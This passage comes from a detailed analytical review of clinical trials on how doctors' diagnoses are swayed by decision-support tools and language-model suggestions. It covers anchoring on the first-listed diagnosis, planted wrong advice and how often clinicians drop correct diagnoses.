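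This fits the idea that the list did badly because of the cases it got wrong, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers if eight cases qualified. The list group would then have given 230 correct answers out of 240, with only ten wrong answers across all eight cases. If every format had been wrong in even one of those cases, at least 20 of the 30 radiologists would have had to reject the list's first entry and find the right diagnosis. Since most of them gave the same answer as the list's first entry when it was wrong in other cases, the advice was very probably right in all eight. The comparison therefore shows only that a list does no harm when its first entry is correct, not what effect it has when that entry is wrong.

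If the advice was right in all eight cases, matching it was the same as being right, so the same figures also give the excess uptake for correct suggestions. The excess was about 18 points for the list, 16 for step-by-step reasoning and 12 for the single diagnosis.

Overall accuracy gives another reason to doubt that the list was to blame. The list's leading diagnosis was right in two fewer cases than the single format's and three fewer than the step-by-step format's, which made it 10 and 15 percentage points less accurate. The radiologists who used the list were only 2.5 and 9.7 points less accurate than the other two groups. If the list had made them unusually gullible, their accuracy should have fallen by more than the gap in the advice's accuracy, unless the second entry led many of them to the right diagnosis.

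The best evidence against the list is a regression in which Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. However, unless they state otherwise, the researchers count a list as correct if any of its five diagnoses is right. If they did so here, the three cases with the right diagnosis in second place count as correct advice, and a radiologist who followed the wrong first entry appears to have erred despite correct advice. The adjustment also can't account for whether some wrong diagnoses were more tempting than others.

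In another analysis, which adjusted for the length of the advice, the list group did 4.8 points worse than the control group. The advice averaged 209 words for the list and 63 for the single diagnosis, and the control group received none. Because length is so closely tied to format, the remaining difference is hard to interpret.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch mistakes?

The match rates offer little support for the claim that step-by-step reasoning made mistakes easier to catch. Radiologists who saw the reasoning matched a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. They also matched a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). If they had accepted a diagnosis only when its reasoning held up, they should have matched it less often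 when the reasoning was wrong. They seem more likely to have judged the diagnosis against what they knew and could see on the scan. The step-by-step group may then have done better mostly because its advice was right more often, although here too the two formats were wrong on different cases.

Spitzer and colleagues also suggest why a list might mislead. Research from the 1970s on fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways something can fail, found that people are poor at noticing missing branches. A list of five diagnoses may likewise look complete, so a radiologist chooses among the five without considering a sixth. This explanation is plausible for the woman with melanoma, whose diagnosis was missing from the list.

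The researchers add that the list did not give explicit reasoning for each diagnosis, but their own example appears to include some. The note on metastatic carcinoma describes it as the best fit, and the notes on the other four diagnoses explain why each is less likely. A radiologist who doubted the first diagnosis would have read a case against every alternative. If the list did increase anchoring, these notes could be the reason, and a list of names alone might have a different effect. To separate the effect of the notes from that of the list, an experiment would have to show the same wrong diagnosis alone, at the top of a list of names, and at the top of a list with notes.

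### The same wrong suggestions, shown and hidden

Unlike the radiology experiment, the Madrid trial has a baseline, because Cusacovich and colleagues recorded the assistant's suggestions even in the consultations where they hid them from the doctor. Doctors who could see the suggestions got a list with brief rationales, so the trial tested a list rather than a single answer.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which doctors could see it and 47 of those in which they could not. In the researchers' adjusted model, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 55.8% of consultations when it was visible and 38.8% when it was hidden, close to the raw figures. The difference is 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). If showing the suggestions had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 9 times in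 100 (P = .09). The trial had only 98 such consultations, too few to rule out either no effect or a very large one.

The researchers have a tie to Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Anyone with a stake in the product would prefer to find no overreliance, so the tie is no reason to suspect that this figure is too high. The researchers have also published the data and code.

Their counts allow a rough estimate of how often the doctors were right when the assistant was wrong, which is more important than how often they matched it. With the suggestions visible, doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 79 consultations, and in 73 of these they matched a correct suggestion. That leaves 6 correct diagnoses that did not match a correct suggestion. With the suggestions hidden, the counts were 61 and 47, which leaves 14. If we assume that all of these came from consultations in which the assistant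 was wrong, the doctors were right in 6 of 51 such consultations (12%) when they could see the wrong suggestion and 14 of 47 (30%) when they could not.

On the same assumption, the share of doctors who made some other mistake was about the same with the suggestions visible (31%) as with them hidden (30%). The wrong suggestions would then have replaced correct diagnoses rather than other errors. This is worse than the match rates alone imply, since a doctor who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another is no less accurate. But the estimate comes from small, unadjusted counts. It also treats every match with a correct suggestion as a correct diagnosis, which may not be true when the assistant rated several diagnoses as highly likely.

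Cusacovich and colleagues divided the cases into quarters by difficulty and found that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter but lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. The suggestions could therefore lower the accuracy of doctors who would have recognized the disease without help. However, the researchers used the unassisted doctors' answers both to rate the difficulty of each case and as the baseline for measuring the assistant's effect. If those doctors happened to do well on a case, it would count as easy and the assistant would also look harmful. Some of the loss in the easy cases and some of the gain in the hard ones must come from using the same answers twice.

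### Mistakes planted on purpose

Language models tend to make mistakes on cases that doctors also find difficult. Researchers can get around this by giving two groups the same cases and planting errors in one group's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to consult prepared ChatGPT-4o recommendations alongside conventional references. Half received the unaltered recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors for three vignettes.

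The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. For their leading diagnosis, they scored 76.1%, compared with 90.5%. After adjustment, the gap in leading-diagnosis scores was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). These scores are percentages of the available points, not the percentage of diagnoses that were correct. According to MedPath, a website that republishes trial registrations, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong diagnosis none.

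Only three of the six vignettes contained errors, so the average understates their effect. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed ones was about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was presumably even larger among those who read the flawed advice.

Automation bias does not explain all of the 37-point gap, although Qazi and colleagues attribute all of it to that. Their study had no group that worked without ChatGPT. The comparison group received unaltered advice on the same three vignettes, and good advice raises scores. A physician who recognized that the recommendation was flawed and worked out the case alone would still tend to score lower than a colleague who had been given the right answer. In the radiology experiment, advice that was probably always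 right raised accuracy by 12 to 18 points over no advice, depending on the format. If correct advice helped the Pakistani physicians by a similar amount, the errors would account for about half of the 37 points. That comparison is loose, since the doctors, cases and scoring were all different, but it suggests that the errors did real damage and that the 37-point gap overstates it.

The physicians saw a list of possible diagnoses rather than a single answer. According to Syfrah, another website that republishes registrations, they were shown ChatGPT-4o's "differential diagnoses" with inaccurate information added to three of them. It is less clear whether the diagnoses were listed in order of likelihood, or whether the errors always affected the leading one. The trial is therefore good evidence that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses, but only indirect evidence about the effect of the first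 diagnosis listed.

### Wrong suggestions without a top position

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, deliberately introduced errors into a display that did not rank diagnoses. They trained an image-recognition network to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven categories, from melanoma to ordinary moles. The screen listed the categories alphabetically with a probability for each, so the most likely diagnosis could be anywhere in the row. The display did not give readers one final answer, although they could easily find the highest probability.

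In the main experiment, 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them certified dermatologists, diagnosed each image alone and then again with help from the network. When they saw the network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. When they changed their diagnosis, they almost always switched to the one with the highest probability. They were also more likely to switch when that probability was much higher than the one for their original diagnosis.

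The researchers then included some faulty output in a test of 155 people. If the network had favoured the correct diagnosis for an image, they rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong category ranked highest. Each test had seven images with the network's real output, two with faulty output and eight photographs taken by patients. The real output raised accuracy by a median of 9.5%, and the faulty output lowered it by a median of 6.3%.

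Every reader first answered without help, and that answer serves as the baseline. A second look at an image can change a diagnosis, but it is unlikely to have made so many readers less accurate, since the same readers improved on the images with real output. The fall in accuracy is therefore convincing evidence that the wrong probabilities caused errors. A tool's natural mistakes could have a larger or smaller effect. A random category is often implausible, which should make it easier to reject. But the researchers altered output that had been correct, so a wrong category could end up with the high probability that the network had given to the right one. The network's own mistakes would often have lower probabilities.

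The readers were not necessarily relying on the network too much, since it was reasonable for them to give a confident suggestion a lot of weight. The network was right about 80% of the time on the standard test images, and the readers were right about 64% of the time unaided. They had no warning that some of the output was faulty, and only two of the 17 images in a test had been altered. The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can mislead readers if it is given a high probability, even if it isn't at the top of a list. In the other trials, the first entry on a ranked list is both the first thing the clinician reads and the one the tool presents as most likely, so those trials can't show which of the two clinicians respond to.

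Tschandl and colleagues also tested a display that showed only the probability that the lesion was malignant, and it did not improve accuracy. This is not a fair comparison between showing several diagnoses and showing one, because readers had to choose among seven categories, three of them malignant, and could not tell from the probability which one the network favoured.

A better argument for showing alternatives is that readers who disagreed with the network typically kept their own diagnosis only if the network had ranked it second or third. Some of this is good judgment, because a diagnosis ranked second or third is more likely to be right than one ranked sixth. But a reader whose diagnosis comes a close second also learns that the network rated it almost as likely as the first suggestion, which a single answer would not have shown her. A fuller display could therefore make it easier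 for her to resist a wrong first suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues propose the opposite effect for their lists. Both effects may well occur, with alternatives supporting clinicians whose own diagnosis is listed and discouraging the others.

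## How often do clinicians drop a correct diagnosis they had already listed?

In the 1990s trial of ILIAD and QMR by Friedman and colleagues, participants who had already listed the correct diagnosis left it off their next list about 15% of the time. The published loss rate is 6% because the researchers divided the losses by all the cases, including those where the participant had not listed the correct diagnosis in the first place.

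The trial ran from 1995 to 1998 at three American academic medical centres, none of which had helped to develop either program. It had 216 participants, divided equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses without help, then used one of the two programs and wrote another list. The researchers lost one participant's data, which left 1,935 pairs of lists.

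| Correct diagnosis | On the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 647 (84.7%) | 117 (15.3%) | 764 |
| Not on the first list | 232 (19.8%) | 939 (80.2%) | 1,171 |

Participants dropped the correct diagnosis in about 15% of the cases where they had listed it at first, and added it in about 20% of the cases where they had missed it. The 232 positive consultations (12.0% of all cases) outnumber the 117 negative ones (6.0%) two to one partly because participants missed the correct diagnosis at first in 61% of cases, which gave them many more chances to gain it than to lose it.

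The difference matters most to a doctor who is usually right. If the rates in the table applied to every doctor, consulting the program would improve accuracy only for those who were right less than 56% of the time on their own. A doctor who was right 80% of the time would lose about 12 correct diagnoses in every 100 cases and gain 4. The rates would probably differ on easier cases, since a doctor who recognizes a disease at once has little reason to drop it. Still, Friedman and colleagues chose hard cases, on which participants began with the correct diagnosis only 39.5% of the time, so the net gain they found may not carry over to routine cases.

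The margin of error on the 15% is also wider than the 2.5 or so percentage points either way that 764 independent opportunities would give. These opportunities aren't independent, because they come from 215 people and 36 cases, and a few cases with tempting wrong answers could account for many of the losses.

### Why did the correct diagnoses disappear?

Participants may have dropped the correct diagnosis because the program's list misled them. They could also have overlooked it on a good list, perhaps because the program displayed it far down. Others may have run out of room on their own lists or written a different list the second time.

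Ordinary variation between two lists is the hardest explanation to rule out, because no group in the trial wrote two lists without using a program in between. The published counts fit two extreme accounts. In the first, ordinary variation caused all 117 losses. If it left average accuracy unchanged, it also caused about 117 of the 232 gains, so the programs caused the other 115 or so and no losses. In the second, nobody would have changed their list without a program, so the programs caused all 232 gains and all 117 losses.

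One result does suggest that the programs influenced what participants wrote. The researchers also scored the quality of each list, and the scores improved more with QMR (by 0.45 standard deviations) than with ILIAD (by 0.20). Writing a list twice should change it by about the same amount whichever program is used in between, so this variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the scores measure net improvement, so QMR's users may have either gained more correct diagnoses or lost fewer.

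ILIAD probably gave misleading lists quite often. In the 1996 pilot by Elstein and colleagues, six internists, four residents and six students each worked through nine cases, first alone and then with ILIAD. The researchers had left the definitive findings out of the case descriptions, and ILIAD's list included the correct diagnosis in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a participant who had already thought of the correct diagnosis would not have found it on the list.

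A participant should not have read much into ILIAD leaving out her diagnosis. Suppose that ILIAD lists the true diagnosis 38% of the time and a given plausible but wrong one 20% of the time (the 20% is invented). If she gave her own diagnosis a 50% chance, she should lower that only to about 44% when ILIAD omits it. ILIAD may well have done better on the cases that participants got right, which would make an omission more informative. But even if it listed the true diagnosis in 60% of those cases, she should still give hers a 33% chance, which is not much of a reason to remove it from her list.

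Researchers who have the program's output for each case can check whether it included the correct diagnosis, and so distinguish a misleading list from a good one that the participant misread. They can also check whether the participant replaced the correct diagnosis with the program's first suggestion. But they can't tell from these records whether the participant would have kept the correct diagnosis without the program.

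In the pilot, Elstein and colleagues measured the position of the correct diagnosis on each participant's list. Using ILIAD did not change that position in more than 70% of cases. In the larger trial, the correct diagnosis stayed on or stayed off the list in 82% of cases. These results are compatible, since some participants must have moved the diagnosis up or down without adding or removing it. The pilot's figure combines rises and falls, so it does not give a rate of harm.

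The pilot also limited participants to six diagnoses, so a participant with a full list had to drop one of her own to add one of ILIAD's, even if she still thought the dropped diagnosis was possible. If the 1999 trial used the same limit, some of its losses could be correct diagnoses that participants had ranked sixth and dropped to make room. The researchers could test this by counting how many losses came from full lists, and from which position.

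A later experiment avoided the problem by letting doctors add the tool's suggestion without dropping a diagnosis of their own. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), doctors named up to three diagnoses for a skin condition, and the researchers counted the tool's suggestion as a fourth if the doctor accepted it. The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 37% to 60% for dermatologists and from 17% to 47% for primary care doctors. These figures slightly overstate the tool's benefit, because any fourth guess has some chance of being right. The researchers also recalculated accuracy with the suggestion replacing the doctor's third diagnosis, which is closer to what clinicians must do when their list is full.

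### When clinicians edit a list instead of writing a new one

The losses did not appear in an experiment that copied much of the ILIAD and QMR design but used Isabel. Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, asked 76 paediatricians and medical students in Britain to assess simulated cases of sick children on a website. The participants entered their diagnoses, tests and treatments, saw ten suggestions from Isabel, and then added or deleted items. In 751 attempts, they included the most likely diagnosis 507 times before seeing the suggestions and 561 times afterwards.

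In all 54 changes, clinicians added a correct diagnosis they had not listed. They did this in 22% of 244 opportunities, close to the 20% for ILIAD and QMR. They never dropped a correct diagnosis in 507 opportunities, whereas at the rate for ILIAD and QMR they would have dropped about 78.

The way participants recorded their answers probably explains part of this. In the earlier trial, participants could lose a diagnosis by not writing it down again. Isabel's users started from their existing list, so they could lose one only by deleting it. They also seem to have had plenty of room for more diagnoses, since the average list grew from 3.9 to 5.7 among those who finished all their cases. This supports the idea that many of the losses with ILIAD and QMR came from rewriting the list or making room on it.

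But the experiments differed in other ways. The version of Isabel in this study did not rank its suggestions by probability, so users had no leading suggestion to anchor on. They spent a median of one minute reading the suggestions and revising their own diagnoses, compared with 22 minutes for a revised list in the trial of ILIAD and QMR. They also could not reread the case, so they had less opportunity to reconsider and drop a correct diagnosis. The cases were a mixture of easy and difficult ones, and two consultants had decided which diagnosis was most likely, so participants who had listed that diagnosis may have had little reason to doubt it.

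Keeping everything made the lists less focused. The average number of irrelevant diagnoses on a list doubled from 0.7 to 1.4, and 9 of the 52 participants who finished all their cases had lower scores for diagnostic quality after using Isabel. Scores depended on how focused a list was as well as how complete, so a participant could keep the correct diagnosis and still score lower.

Isabel's users also deleted parts of their plans. They removed 64 tests that the expert panel considered important, from 44 of the 751 attempts, and added 86. They removed 34 important treatment steps and added 58. Isabel suggested only diagnoses, so they weren't following advice to cancel anything, although a newly added diagnosis may have made some of the earlier tests seem unnecessary. A patient who misses an important test can come to harm even if the correct diagnosis is still on the doctor's list. (Two of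 the researchers worked for the company that makes Isabel, but they reported these deletions alongside the gains.)

In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006) then studied Isabel with real patients at four hospitals outside London. Between December 2002 and April 2003, junior doctors could consult it about any acutely ill child whose diagnosis they were unsure of. The doctors recorded their own diagnoses and plans first, then edited them after seeing ten suggestions grouped by body system. A panel of four consultants decided which diagnoses a safe assessment of each child had to include, and called a work-up unsafe if it fell short of this minimum.

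In the 104 cases the panel assessed, doctors' work-ups were unsafe in 47 (45.2%) before the doctors saw Isabel's suggestions and in 34 (32.7%) afterwards. In five more cases, Isabel displayed an appropriate diagnosis that the doctor had missed, and the doctor ignored it. The benefit looks smaller if we count only the child's discharge diagnosis, which doctors added in three of the 104 cases.

The researchers also looked for harm and found that no doctor deleted a diagnosis the panel considered significant or added a harmful test or treatment. This is reassuring, but only 57 of the work-ups were safe to begin with. If doctors made one in 20 such work-ups unsafe, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 57 would have stayed safe. The study does make a rate of 15% very unlikely, at least for doctors who edit their lists and consult the tool because they are unsure. It is weaker evidence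 about all the doctors who wanted help, because failed logins, unfinished entries and missing medical records removed most of their 595 attempts to use Isabel from the analysis.

In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors* (2016), 26 clinicians each diagnosed eight cases before and after using a specialist program. The share of answers that missed both the correct diagnosis and its general category fell from 28% to 15%, even though the clinicians listed fewer diagnoses. They were evidently removing mostly wrong ones. But the drop is a net change, so some clinicians may have removed the correct diagnosis while a larger number corrected their lists.

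### When the tool contradicts the clinician

The 15% loss rate for ILIAD and QMR covers every case in which the participant began with the correct diagnosis, including those in which the program supported it. The rate was probably higher when the program's output conflicted with the diagnosis, because clinicians then had more reason to drop it.

In *Do physicians value decision support?*, Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) asked 52 dermatologists to rate how malignant the skin lesions in 25 images looked and recommend whether to cut each one out. The dermatologists then saw a decision-support tool's rating and recommendation and could revise their own. When their assessment conflicted with the tool's, they changed their diagnosis in 24% of cases.

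The 24% includes changes for the better as well as changes for the worse, so it doesn't directly measure how often dermatologists gave up a correct answer. Because the only question was whether to cut out the lesion, either the dermatologist or the tool was right whenever they disagreed. If the dermatologists were as likely to follow bad advice as good advice, they gave up about 24% of the correct answers that the tool contradicted. The share may have been lower, because they changed their minds less often when they were confident.

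Dreiseitl and Binder also found no difference in dermatologists' willingness to follow advice to remove a lesion versus advice to leave it. This is surprising because leaving a melanoma in place is much more dangerous than removing a harmless mole, so a cautious doctor should need more persuasion to withdraw a recommendation to operate than to make one.

In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) directly counted how often doctors dropped a correct answer, but for prescriptions rather than diagnoses. Twenty-six British general practitioners chose a prescription for each of 20 written scenarios, saw advice from a simulated tool, and could then change their answer. The advice was correct for 70% of the 520 answers and wrong for the rest, in random order. The doctors had the right prescription 262 times before the advice and 303 times after it.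 They switched from wrong to right 68 times and from right to wrong 27 times. Fifteen of the 26 doctors switched from right to wrong at least once.

The losses are 5.2% of all answers, close to the 6.0% for ILIAD and QMR, and 10% of the answers that were right to begin with. But a doctor whose prescription was right had little reason to change it unless the advice was wrong. Goddard therefore divides the 27 losses by the 156 answers with wrong advice, which gives 17.3%. This still understates the risk to a doctor who is right, because in about half of those 156 answers the doctor had already chosen the wrong prescription and had no correct answer to lose.

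Because Goddard randomized which advice was wrong, we can estimate how many initially correct answers received wrong advice. Doctors were right at first in 50.4% of all answers, so they should have been right at first in about 79 of the 156 that then received wrong advice. They abandoned the correct prescription in 27 of these, or about a third. By the same method, doctors started out wrong and received correct advice in about 181 answers, and they switched to the right prescription in 68 of them, or 38%. Doctors therefore accepted wrong advice against a correct prescription almost as readily as they accepted correct advice against a wrong one. Goddard reaches a similar conclusion from the 95 switches between right and wrong answers. Of these, 28% were for the worse, which is what we would expect if doctors followed the advice regardless of its quality, since 30% of it was wrong.

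As Goddard acknowledges, some of these doctors may have switched because they were unsure. They might have changed their minds without any advice. But doctors would then also have dropped some correct prescriptions that the tool confirmed, and Goddard treats all 27 losses as responses to wrong advice. If that is right, the advice is the most likely cause. This isn't proof, because confirmation from the tool could itself have stopped doctors from changing their minds. The doctors also could not reread the scenario after seeing the advice, so they had to weigh the advice against their memory of the patient.

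Other published figures may also look low because of their denominator. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital safety staff, reports that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. It attributes the range to a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), *Automation bias*. If the studies behind that range divided by all their cases, as Friedman and colleagues did, the risk of switching is considerably higher than 11% for a clinician who is right when the tool is wrong.

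## Do clinicians neglect correct diagnoses lower on the list?

Clinicians leave out correct diagnoses that a tool has displayed, sometimes in a small minority of cases and in others in more than half. It is much less certain that they do so because the diagnosis is low on the list.

The older tools often placed the correct diagnosis low on their lists. Riches and colleagues give four figures for its average position: 2.3, 9, 10 and 10.7. A few very low positions can distort such an average. If the correct diagnosis is first, second, third and 34th in four cases, its average position is tenth, although a clinician who read three entries would have found it in three of the four cases. Still, a clinician who never read past the first few entries would have missed many of the correct diagnoses these tools listed.

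*Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 2003) is the most direct study of the effect of position. Seventy internal medicine residents received two to four hours of training on QMR, had online access to it for two months, and then worked through four difficult written cases each. The cases were all rare or atypical, but a user who got the most out of QMR would have found the correct diagnosis among its first 20 suggestions. For each case, the residents wrote a differential diagnosis, consulted QMR however they liked, and then revised it. They also saved the last QMR screen they viewed for each case. Eight of the 280 screens were missing, which left 272 cases to analyse.

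Earlier studies of these programs had mostly recorded, at best, whether the correct diagnosis was on the program's list. The saved screens also showed its position. Berner and colleagues grouped the positions in fives and treated the first ten as prominent. Berner and colleagues had already included the first ten in 1996 as one of seven ways of scoring such programs. QMR's order depended on the findings each resident entered, so two residents working on the same case could see the correct diagnosis in very different places.

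Residents' changes to their diagnoses were related to whether the correct one was in QMR's first ten, as we would expect if they read the top of the list and neglected the rest. This link is also relevant to the earlier trial of ILIAD and QMR, in which participants dropped some correct diagnoses, because it suggests that the list's contents influenced the changes and that residents weren't just writing a slightly different list the second time.

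### Residents chose what QMR displayed

The link does not prove that a low position causes neglect, because the researchers did not assign positions at random. Residents who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. A resident who suspects a disease tends to enter the findings that point to it, and QMR then ranks it higher. That resident would probably have kept the diagnosis at any rank.

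Looking only at residents who missed the diagnosis at first removes the most obvious form of this problem, but differences in skill can still produce the same pattern. As an invented example, suppose 100 residents did not think of the disease before using QMR. Forty are good at picking out the important findings, and QMR puts the disease in the first ten for 30 of them and lower down for the other 10. The remaining 60 are less good at it, and QMR puts the disease in the first ten for only 15 of them. Suppose also that the skilled residents recognize the disease 60% of the time and the others 20%, wherever it is on the list. Then 21 of the 45 residents who have it in the first ten will add it (47%), compared with 15 of the 55 who have it lower down (27%). Position appears to make a difference of about 20 percentage points, although it has no effect in this example.

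Users differ in how well they describe a case. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* (2026) reports an experiment by Schramm and colleagues in which doctors described brain scans to a language model and received possible diagnoses. Independent experts rated the descriptions from neuroradiologists, who specialize in such scans, as the most correct and complete, and those from residents in neurology and neurosurgery as the least. A randomized trial, *Appropriate semantic qualifiers increase diagnostic accuracy when using a clinical decision support system*, shows that the wording affects the result. Semantic qualifiers are clinical terms that sum up a patient's story. For panic disorder, the appropriate ones were "paroxysmal attack" (one that begins suddenly) and two symptoms such as palpitations and lightheadedness.

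The 272 cases in the QMR study also had only four different correct diagnoses among them. If one disease was both easy for QMR to rank highly and easy for residents to recognize once they saw its name, that disease alone could have produced much of the link.

Another problem is that the study compared diagnoses in the first ten with all the others, including those missing from the saved screen. QMR may never have displayed some of these, in which case the resident couldn't have neglected them. Residents may have seen others on an earlier screen, since they saved only the last one. The comparison therefore combines the effect of listing a diagnosis 15th instead of fifth with the effect of not showing it, and the second effect could easily be larger.

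Even a true effect of position would not necessarily be anchoring. QMR ranked a disease low when the findings the resident entered gave it little support, so her mistake may have been to leave out an important finding. Reading further down the list might not have corrected that mistake.

The design rules out lack of space as the reason residents left a diagnosis out. They could write up to 20 diagnoses, as many as QMR needed to include the correct one when used at its best. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2015) reports that the limit was six in the 1990s trial of ILIAD and QMR. A participant in that trial who read a list of 20 carefully would still have had to leave most of it out.

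Clinicians can also disregard advice that isn't ranked below other suggestions. Berner and colleagues cite a report by Galanter and colleagues in which the doctor in charge repeatedly ignored a system's warning of a medication overdose. If doctors can ignore advice that prominent, they would probably have rejected some of the correct diagnoses they miss at the bottom of a list even if those had been at the top.

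### Better lists, better diagnoses

An earlier QMR study avoids part of the problem with residents' choices. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 1999), 67 internists, 35 family physicians and six other physicians used QMR on written cases. The researchers prepared three sets of eight cases and classified each case in advance by its difficulty and by how good QMR's information on it could be. A physician's skill at entering findings could therefore affect what QMR displayed, but not how the case was classified.

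The cases gave each patient's history, examination and basic laboratory results, but no test that settled the diagnosis. The physicians did not know whether a case was meant to be easy or hard, or whether QMR's knowledge base included the correct disease. They had to use QMR's case analysis function, which turns a set of findings into possible diagnoses, and could also use its other functions.

Physicians did better on the easier cases and on those for which QMR could provide better information. The second result suggests that they didn't ignore the program's output entirely, but the comparison is between different cases. QMR does well on diseases with distinctive findings, and physicians may do well on the same diseases without help. Classifying the cases by difficulty reduces this problem, though cases in the same category can still differ in how recognizable they are.

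The study provides less evidence about the effect of a diagnosis's position on the list. Better information from QMR could mean that the correct diagnosis was higher on the list, that it was on the list at all, or that the entries around it were more relevant. Each could help even a physician who read every entry with equal care.

### How many displayed diagnoses do clinicians leave out?

A trial of a Google language model gives a better idea of how much clinicians leave out, but not of where it was on the list. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of PaLM 2 adapted for differential diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two to each case. Both first wrote a differential diagnosis unaided. One then revised theirs using search engines and standard medical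 references, and the other used those and the model.

| | Correct diagnosis among the first ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search and references | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with the model as well | 51.7% |
| Model alone | 59.1% |

Clinicians who used the model did better than unaided colleagues, but worse than if they had copied its ten suggestions. They closed about 70% of the gap in performance between their unaided colleagues and the model.

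The remaining 7.4 points are not the rate at which clinicians passed over the correct diagnosis. They are a net figure, because clinicians must sometimes have had the correct diagnosis when the model did not:

P(only the model has it) = P(model has it) − P(clinician has it) + P(only the clinician has it)

If the last term is zero, clinicians left out the model's correct diagnosis in 7.4% of all cases, or 12.5% of those in which the model had it. This is the lowest possible rate. We can get a higher estimate by assuming that clinicians did as well on the cases the model missed as they did unaided on the whole set. They would then have had the correct diagnosis in 33.6% of the 40.9% of cases that the model missed, or 13.7% of all cases. Adding this to 7.4% gives 21.1% of all cases, or about 36% of those in which the model had the correct diagnosis.

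The true rate probably lies between these two estimates, since cases that a language model gets wrong tend to be hard for clinicians too. The calculation also assumes that the clinicians saw the same ten suggestions that the researchers scored. But the clinicians used the model through a chat interface, where a different question can produce a different list. Some diagnoses that a clinician appears to have omitted may therefore not have been on that clinician's list.

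None of this shows whether the omitted diagnoses were low on the list. A clinician who rejected a correct first suggestion widens the gap as much as one who never read a correct ninth suggestion. A clinician may also have considered the correct diagnosis and rejected it. That is still an omission error, but it is not inattention, and moving the diagnosis up the list might not have changed her mind.

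The Japanese trial of AI-generated lists allows a limit to be put on neglect of lower entries. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, it was first for 44 of the physicians' answers and fourth or lower for the other 44. Even if all 14 omission errors came from the answers with lower positions, physicians would have left the diagnosis out in 32% of those answers and included it in 68%. Many of them would have thought of it without the list. But the result is hard to square with the idea that doctors routinely miss whatever is below the first few entries, at least on a list of ten. (The three radiology cases with the correct diagnosis in second place could have provided another check, but the published results do not separate them from the rest.)

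### A list without a ranking

If clinicians neglect lower entries because they assume the list is ordered by likelihood, removing the ranking should help. The two 2006 studies used an unranked version of Isabel, which matched the clinician's free-text description against written descriptions of diseases and grouped the results by body system. It was meant to remind doctors of diagnoses they might have forgotten, not to show which was most likely.

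Such a display still puts some suggestions before others. Ramnarayan and colleagues describe suggestions in sets of ten, up to 30 in total, so a doctor who read only the first set could miss two-thirds of a full list. Grouping by body system may also draw a doctor's attention to the system she already suspects. A child with stomach pain might have pneumonia, and a doctor who read only the bowel diseases would not see it.

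Isabel's users did improve, though not by much. In the experiment with simulated cases, Ramnarayan and colleagues scored each participant's diagnoses for quality, and the average rose from 0.383 to 0.426, or about 11%. Kostopoulou and colleagues give another result, for 39 physicians who each diagnosed 12 cases. The number of cases in which they failed to include every clinically important diagnosis fell from an average of 5.06 to 4.61. This looks like independent support, but it is almost certainly the same experiment. Kostopoulou and colleagues left out 13 medical students, and 39 plus 13 makes exactly the 52 participants who finished all their cases in the simulated-case study. (They describe the physicians as internists, but the participants in that study worked in paediatrics.)

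We can't tell how much the lack of ranking contributed to these gains, because neither study had a group that used a ranked version of Isabel. But the simulated cases allow a rough estimate of how often doctors took up a correct diagnosis from an unranked list. Participants added the most likely diagnosis in 22% of the attempts in which they had first missed it. In an early evaluation, Isabel's list included the correct diagnosis more than 90% of the time. If it also did so in 90% of these attempts, participants added the diagnosis about a quarter of the time when it was displayed. Isabel may well have done worse on the cases that participants missed, but even if it displayed the diagnosis in only half of these attempts, participants who saw it left it out more often than they added it.

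So doctors can pass over a large share of correct suggestions even when the list is unranked. Some had probably already considered the diagnosis and rejected it. The doctors also worked quickly and didn't have the case in front of them to check whether a new suggestion fitted.

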